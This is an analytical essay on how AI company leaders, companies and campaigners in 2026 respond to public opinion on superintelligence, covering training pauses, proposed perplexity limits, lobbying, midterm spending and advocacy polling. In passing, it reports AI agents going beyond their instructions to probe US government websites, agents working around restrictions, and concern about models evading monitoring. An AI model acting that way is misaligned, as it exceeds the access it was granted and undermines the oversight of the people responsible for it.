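Executives from three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions if AI was to be democratic. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), Altman again placed OpenAI between blind optimism and doomerism, and set out three principles: people should stay at the centre of decisions, the gains should serve them, and the technology should give individuals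 more power.

Less than two weeks later, Altman's emphasis was very different. He told Politico, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening," in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He contrasted his view with that of people who think AI is so dangerous that a single company should hold it and share out the proceeds, and he said that significant differences with Anthropic over regulation remained. Anthropic replied that the rules it wanted would apply only to the most advanced models.

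The two statements are compatible, because Altman told Politico that the world should not accept a serious loss of control. A diplomat who heard the first and a businessman who read the second might still form different impressions of him. But the October remark is hard to explain as an attempt to please the public. Altman was asking people to accept some harm from the misuse of AI, and days earlier Quinnipiac had reported that Americans worried more about such misuse than about AI agents acting on their own.

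Reports from inside the companies that autumn suggest which pressures their leaders felt. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to show that staff could overrule one of the company's most senior people. A week later, in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) reported that leading AI developers were holding military-style exercises, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. This suggests that they take latent public opinion seriously. Preventing a revolt would require them to change what they build, but they may be preparing only to survive one.

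On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Lehane set out five AI tests for the 2028 presidential election in a memo. He warned that support for a moratorium on data centres could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. Many politicians voted for that war when it was popular and regretted it once it was not. In effect, Lehane was telling candidates that the majority now opposed to local data centres will not last. He was trying to change politicians' forecasts of public opinion, which makes sense if, as Stimson and colleagues argue, politicians act on such forecasts.

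### The November dispute over human control

In November several company heads began to argue about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once there is statistical evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it becomes irrational to insist on driving yourself, and they would extend the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention.

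Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Both agreed with the large majority of Americans who want AI kept under human control.

Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it was "pouring fuel" on the backlash against AI. Her sources are anonymous, and she does not report that anyone changed a policy as a result. But this is the most direct evidence so far that public opinion affects how heads of AI companies want their industry to talk. Their fear was reasonable, since that same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given humanity dominion over the Earth and had not given it "to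 robots, not to agents".

Amodei replied within hours that he opposed handing government over to AI and would never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". He said he would let AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where this would save lives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports that he in turn accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without making their products any different.

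His distinction fits most of what he had said before. In February he had wanted to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even where they made worse decisions. The distinction fits less well with an older passage in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. That role is closer to governing than to driving. He offered it only as one possibility, though, and could reasonably say that he wasn't recommending it.

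The charge of positioning also applies to the man who made it. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before he replied, and on the day of his reply they fell below their opening-day price. New shareholders had good reason to want the story about surrendering free will to go away. Altman had already said at the beginning of September that people should run the future, so he did not invent that position for the November quarrel, though it was certainly useful to him by then.

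### Sincerity and image

The main argument that these men mean what they say is that they have been saying it for years. Musk and Altman were warning about superintelligence before they founded OpenAI. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. They also say things that no publicist would advise. Musk still predicts that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", and during a backlash Altman asked the world to accept some harm. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move as slowly as Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, which he would have no reason to do if he only wanted to keep regulators away.

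Their own statements give some reason to think that the heads of AI companies are managing their image. Altman has blamed AI's unpopularity on the industry's message and proposed a better one, and he repeats his favourite phrases from speech to speech. His tone also varies with the occasion, from "awesome for the world" in July to "sobering" in September. Anthropic issued its boldest warnings while it was preparing to sell shares. Many outsiders think its conduct contradicts its warnings. In the week of the share sale, the Future of Life Institute's signed statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused it of rushing towards what it warns about.

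Both cases can be right, since someone who fears a technology can also hire people to advise him on how to talk about it. On present evidence, public opinion has affected the phrases company heads use more than their calls to slow down, which followed technical progress, a serious accident and rivals' announcements more closely than any poll. Speeches alone cannot show whether company policy also changed. Anthropic's June essay and Amodei's September plan both made a slowdown depend on agreements that did not yet exist. On 30 November, Amodei committed Anthropic for the first time to training a model later than it had planned.

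## What AI companies have done: safety commitments, lobbying and election spending

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back the training of their most advanced models, a bigger sacrifice than making a speech. Asking whether outsiders can check such steps, whether they resemble what people ask for in surveys, and whether they could make a law less likely can help show how far they respond to public opinion.

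### Pauses in training

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the summer pause, which followed the Hugging Face hack and came with a shift of resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a second pause in late September, which OpenAI announced hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on outside websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

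OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, since its rivals kept working, but the company gave no figure. The incidents are the most obvious reason for the pause. Lawmakers and technical experts, though not President Trump, were also pressing AI companies to slow down, so fear of the reaction may have made OpenAI act faster.

The pause was close to what most Americans said they wanted in a Quinnipiac poll that month, except that OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also kept its larger aims. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published on 21 September, put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

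According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and other safety projects. The delay did not affect the models already on sale to customers.

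Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given how quickly Anthropic had been progressing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of a year entirely would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic lost less than that, since it could keep improving the models it had already pretrained.

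ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after their stock market debut. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little money or help its reputation, or they may have been reacting to something else. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which, but the rise weakens the idea that a company must choose between restraint and its share price.

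The delay is also hard to check. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's paragraph on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that the delay would end around the time the new Congress was seated.

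Anthropic is better able to answer such doubts than most companies. It let METR review internal data and interview staff, and it has begun working with the outside evaluators Amodei promised in September. If those evaluators could publish their findings about the training schedule, the public would not need to rely on Amodei's word.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic loses only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Anthropic also decides which models the rule covers. The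 rule matters mostly as a precedent, since a law could later lengthen the wait and apply it to every developer.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its original safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them, which would have required it to pause in some circumstances. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic made a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

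Public opinion cannot explain this change, which went against most Americans' existing view that AI was advancing too quickly. Kaplan's reason was competition, which is a serious concern. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one may build the most powerful system. But this reasoning also means that a company may abandon a promise when competition makes it hard to keep.

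Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model, at a time of its own choosing. That counts in its favour, but a voluntary delay protects the public less than the old promise would have, because the promise applied even when keeping it was inconvenient. That is when people outside the company most need it. Anthropic had recently withdrawn a stronger commitment when it made the November ones, which matters in judging them.

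### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

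To tell how close a model is to a limit, developers would need a common measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported his proposal). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

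perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the passage has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below. Researchers often use the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity and contains the same information.

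OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its advantages as a measure are that it is a single number and that developers already track it. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, admitting that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. This disclosure is the only part of the proposal that has required a sacrifice from OpenAI, and Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for making it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

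The rest of the plan commits OpenAI to very little so far. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that do not, so a company could endorse the whole plan and still train its next model on schedule. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is much the same reason Kaplan gave for dropping Anthropic's pledge.

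Requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before each increase in AI capability resembles what most Americans tell pollsters they want. But they would rather leave such decisions to scientific organisations and regulators than to technology companies. OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but unless a specific body is given these decisions, the companies would make them by default.

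Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results on tasks such as coding. This can make the model far more capable without changing the loss that the limit would use.

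He supported this with a comparison of OpenAI's models, summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss set between those two would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

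Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat, at almost no cost, by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

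Kaplan works for a competitor, but an independent estimate supports his first point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download and compared those with equal perplexity over time. Their capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and a real cap would give companies a new reason to find other ways to improve their models.

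Halving the speed would still be a large change, and closer to what most Americans say they want than anything either company has done. The exchange also had some value because two rivals published figures that companies rarely share. But it was a technical discussion about how to set a limit, and neither company has accepted one yet.

### Codes and accords

Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers how its models should behave, not how fast the company builds them. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in the education magazine *THE Journal* in September 2026, the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it.

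Microsoft's draft code addresses the most widespread public demand, that AI stay under human control, and its instruction to fail is a sensible response to agents that work around restrictions. But Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and planned for a revised version to guide development only from 2027. Until then, the code requires little of Microsoft beyond the time spent writing it. Once it is in use, outsiders could test whether Microsoft's models follow it, which is easier than checking a company's training schedule.

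The accord that developers signed at the White House in September is vaguer and has more signatories, with six companies according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In the experiments on environmental programmes, voluntary measures like this one, which cover most of an industry, did most to weaken demand for stricter laws. The accord might have the opposite effect if the White House makes it binding.

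The communications professor Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares on the promise of enormous revenue. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that outside regulation should change what companies find profitable. His objection applies even to sincere executives, because a company that sets its own limits must keep choosing them over money.

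### Asking for laws and lobbying over them

In public, at least, Amodei supports legislation. In his November essay, he asks Congress for risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a power to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

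This package is closer to what the public wants in surveys than anything else a large developer has proposed. It would put outsiders in charge of testing, and demand for outside oversight is the survey finding that changes least when questions are reworded. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and drawing others along with it.

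In reply to that objection, Amodei describes another way outside attitudes influence companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in it. He has seen something similar with customers and the press. So a company may copy a safety practice to attract staff, even if voters have never heard of it.

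A company risks little by calling for a law until Congress is close to passing one. The three bills that Amodei named and asked Congress to pass concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would mainly burden chip firms and Anthropic's Chinese competitors rather than Anthropic. A better test of Anthropic's commitment will be whether its lobbyists defend the rest of the package when legislators begin to write it.

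American law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on all subjects, not just AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. This spending shows that the companies want influence, but not whether their private requests match their public statements. Comparing the two would be the best way to tell whether a company has really changed its position or is only tailoring what it says in public.

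### Money in the midterm elections

The companies and their leaders put far more into the 2026 midterms than OpenAI or Anthropic had spent on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest was Leading the Future, which opposes separate state laws on AI and supports a single national framework. It began in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state elections.

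On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards and works through its own super PACs. The two industry-backed efforts had over nine times that amount at the time, although Public First Action was also seeking other donors. All these figures date from the start of the election year, so they are minimums for the whole campaign.

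When Anthropic announced its gift, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and said it agreed. It was giving public opinion as a reason for spending a large sum, but it had favoured regulation for years, so the poll may only have given it a good argument for something it already wanted. Less than two weeks after announcing this money to promote rules for the industry, Anthropic loosened its own rules by dropping its pause commitment.

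Brockman's two roles are harder to reconcile, because he signed OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence after helping to fund Leading the Future, a committee that fights state AI laws. He could consistently support national or international rules while opposing state ones. But Congress had passed no such national rules when the committee began its campaign, so defeating state laws would have left developers with fewer limits in the meantime.

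The committee's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. In his Democratic primary for Congress, some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. That link was damaging among Manhattan Democrats but unrelated to the committee's reason for opposing him. In Texas, the committee promoted a Republican, Chris Gober, as an ally of Trump.

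A nonprofit linked to Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign promoting AI's benefits and a national framework. So its strategists were willing to praise AI to influence policy, even though they chose other subjects to sway voters in these races. Public First Action began with advertisements for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. Blackburn had helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, and Ricketts wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

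The committee opposed the candidate because of his AI law but avoided AI in its advertisements against him, which suggests that it did not expect its own position to win votes. It had good reason, since surveys find that few Americans want less regulation. But a strategist might also avoid AI because he thinks voters care more about another issue, such as immigration, even if they would agree with him about AI. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024, when its super PACs spent heavily on advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

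The candidates' results were mixed. Bores lost. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future supported former members of Congress Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a super PAC funded through Public First Action spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, a challenger from her left. Allam made the AI money a campaign issue, so support even from a committee that favours safeguards can be a liability for a candidate.

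None of these races was a vote on superintelligence, and Bores's defeat in a crowded primary does not show that his AI law was unpopular. Other politicians could still conclude that sponsoring such a law attracts well-funded opposition, while the voters who approve of the law may not notice. A super PAC can discourage legislation this way without changing anyone's mind about AI.

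## How commentators and campaigners use public opinion

Most people already tell pollsters that they want limits on superintelligence, so campaigners for limits rarely need to win the public over. Getting people to act on that view is harder. Campaigners use opinion research to show politicians and companies that the public agrees with them, and to find words that will motivate people. One campaign has also made public support part of its demand.

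### Polls as an argument

When the Future of Life Institute launched a statement against superintelligence in October 2025, its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a line printed by Fortune (2025) and other outlets. The figure comes from Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, in which 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The other 95% includes the 64% who said never or not until it is safe, but also 16% who took a position in between, about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, and about 4% who probably had no opinion.

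Read literally, the claim is defensible, since someone content with normal business may not want a race. But the Future of Life Institute also wrote that only 5% supported the "status quo", while the pollster, Bryson Gillette, counted 16% as accepting development "under current conditions". The 16% figure is fairer, because it is reasonable to describe the current situation as companies building AI through normal business. The institute could have made much the same point with that figure, which is still a small minority.

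*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, making the broader claim that no AI developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute had. The claim about the institute is overstated, because it had asked only Americans.

In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports public support for eight proposals that the group tested through YouGov, several of which it was already campaigning for. The most popular, at 87%, was a safety regime for AI development, and the least popular, at 60%, was a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI. *Time* magazine covered the poll under the headline *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025), which is accurate but leaves out the stronger support for ordinary regulation. ControlAI also wrote that 73% favoured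 "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping development or only slowing it.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a second British project for which YouGov also did the fieldwork, describes the same public very differently. Based on 2,911 adults and five focus groups, it concludes that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop". Diffusion studied attitudes to AI in general, so people could want AI to continue and still oppose superintelligence. But a minister who saw only one of these summaries would get a poor idea of what British voters want.

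The AI Policy Institute asks more demanding questions than most campaigners, because it usually sets a policy against the strongest objection to it, but it still has to choose which answers to add together. In its June 2026 survey, half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let states do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from doing so at all. The institute combined the first two groups and announced that 70% want states to keep some authority. Combining the first and last groups would show that 66% accept federal rules in place of state ones, so lobbyists on both sides can quote the same survey.

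The institute also polls where elections are close. In January it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in contested House districts, and in battleground Senate races it found that 55% of respondents were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall, who handles government affairs at the AI Policy Network, said the results showed "why we need AI legislation now", according to the AI Policy Institute. Politicians in close races are a sensible audience for this argument because they have the most reason to anticipate what voters will do. However, the survey question measured how people feel about AI, not whether it would change their vote.

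The consumer group Public Citizen mostly collects other people's polls. Its *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) opens with the claim that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". None of the roughly two dozen polls it lists shows a large majority against developing AI altogether, but several show majorities for delay. In one, 64% wanted a pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In two others, 72% (2023) and 66% (Ipsos, 2026) wanted AI to slow down. In the Ipsos poll, 76% also felt that people need to keep up with AI's advance.

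Public Citizen also says its findings hold across "the past decade", but its oldest poll dates from December 2021. Five of its polls come from the AI Policy Institute. The evidence for its main claim, that people want regulation, is much stronger. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

### Whether prominent voices share the public's worries

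Polls might matter less if the best-known people in AI already worried about the same things as everyone else. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the hopes and fears of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, entered theirs on an interactive website. Three of the researchers read *Time*'s interviews with the people on the list and sorted passages about AI's uses and effects into hopes and fears.

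The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits. The influential people saw many benefits and talked about keeping AI under control through regulation. Among them, academics, younger people and non-billionaires came closest to the public's views. Influential women and people of colour often had different views from those in the public sample, so a more diverse panel of experts would not necessarily represent the public better.

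Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people stress regulation to draw attention away from making money. Their data cannot show this, because it records what people said and not why. Only 31% of the people on the list came from industry, and someone who shared the public's fear and had thought about remedies would also call for regulation. The two groups also answered in different settings. People will probably express more fears on a website that asks for them directly than in a magazine interview about their achievements.

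### Finding words that make people act

Some campaigners doubt that extinction is the right thing to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want stronger AI rules and argue that warnings of human extinction have failed to build a movement for them. They give three psychological reasons:

- People tend to push away reminders of death.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
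- People engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Research on other subjects has found these effects, but the paper states that it has no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an apparent exception because it did move the public. The paper attributes this to the fact that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of them remembered the Second World War.

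Search data partly supports this. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

To test the idea more directly, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find what would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In its simplest form, a message's score is

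score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A hypothetical message that people picked as best 1,000 times and as worst 650 times would score 0.1.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about extinction scored lowest, ranking last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

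The ranking is useful, but the scores are relative, so they do not show how many more people would sign a petition after reading about jobs than after reading about extinction or nothing at all. Measuring that would require a control group and a real petition. Three messages are also a small sample of each theme. One odd line about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health average considerably, and without it that theme would have scored zero. Even the highest-ranked theme may disappoint campaigners, because people in focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely thought of them as a political issue, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

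Bryson Gillette's survey, completed about two weeks earlier, suggests the opposite. In it, 66% of respondents said the risk of extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and the same share said so of loss of control. These were the top two risks on the list. On a separate list for expert-level AI, 64% said AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it, and 61% said the same of mass unemployment.

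The two results conflict less than they appear to. A rating question lets people call every risk a good reason to oppose superhuman AI, and all six risks scored between 61% and 66%. Choosing between messages forces people to set priorities. People may also consider a risk a good reason to oppose a technology without being motivated to write to a legislator about it.

Knowledge seems to matter too. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of people who scored well on AI knowledge called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. Campaigners who talk about extinction may therefore find informed audiences more receptive than the general public. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face hack, which gave people a concrete example of loss of control. Someone should repeat the test to see whether having such an example changes people's answers.

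Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners begin with concerns about jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to push for general rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Such rules would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might adopt only age limits for chatbots.

This resembles crafted talk, because the campaigners chose their policy before deciding how to argue for it. The worries about jobs and children are real, though, and the campaigners' proposed rules would address some of them. But campaigners should not count a parent who signs a petition about chatbots as a supporter of limits on superintelligence.

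The Future of Life Institute has moved in a similar direction, whether or not this research influenced it. In February 2026 it launched *Protect What's Human*, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules. In March it announced a partnership with Florida to protect families from AI companion apps.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's best-known demand is its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". The institute had collected about 134,000 signatures by June 2026.

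A favourable poll normally helps campaigners argue for a law, but in this campaign polls could also determine when the law ends. The institute published its own survey with the statement, as evidence that the public had not agreed. If a legislature adopted the condition, it would have to decide who asks the question, how it is worded, and what share of which country's public counts as "strong". The statement leaves these questions open, so it is easier to sign but harder to turn into law.

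Few political documents have had such an odd mixture of supporters. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, along with Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. For Bannon this meant opposing the White House. Days earlier its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes. (The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

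Religious signatories include the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump, and Paolo Benanti, who advises Pope Leo XIV on AI. Benanti's signature shows that at least one papal adviser supports the idea, but it does not commit the Pope himself.

Zaller's theory of elite cues suggests that such a range of supporters is valuable because a cause backed by both Bannon and Rice is less likely to become associated with one party. The drawback is that the signatories do not all want the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Fry said there was no need to reach for superintelligence at all. Americans who want restraint are divided in the same way.

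Few of the people building AI signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none of them from the companies' leadership. The only chief executive it found was Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer z.AI. Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later, but that statement did not ask for a prohibition, and AI had also advanced much further by then.

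### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Campaigners can also attack a company's reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

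This campaign did not include a poll because the campaigners were aiming more at investors, recruits and customers than at voters. They were trying to take away Anthropic's reputation for safety in the week when the most investors were paying attention.

The Center for AI Safety gave two accounts of its role in the statement. Its launch press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, its newsletter said that the centre had led the statement, which by then had over 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The first account makes the statement sound more like a spontaneous gathering of opinion than it was.

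Even so, the coalition was broad, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, several winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computing, and the heads of groups that want to pause AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Émile Torres, one of that movement's fiercest critics. Another signatory, Gary Marcus, doubts that systems like today's chatbots can ever become superintelligent. He can doubt this and still think that a company is misleading people about safety, and he said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic.

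They could agree because the statement is loosely worded. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Verdon has almost the opposite complaint. He fears that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on its competitors, according to Dellinger (2026) in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*. The phrase "lobbied for self-serving regulation" covers both complaints, so the signatures wouldn't help a politician decide whether to make the rules stricter or looser.

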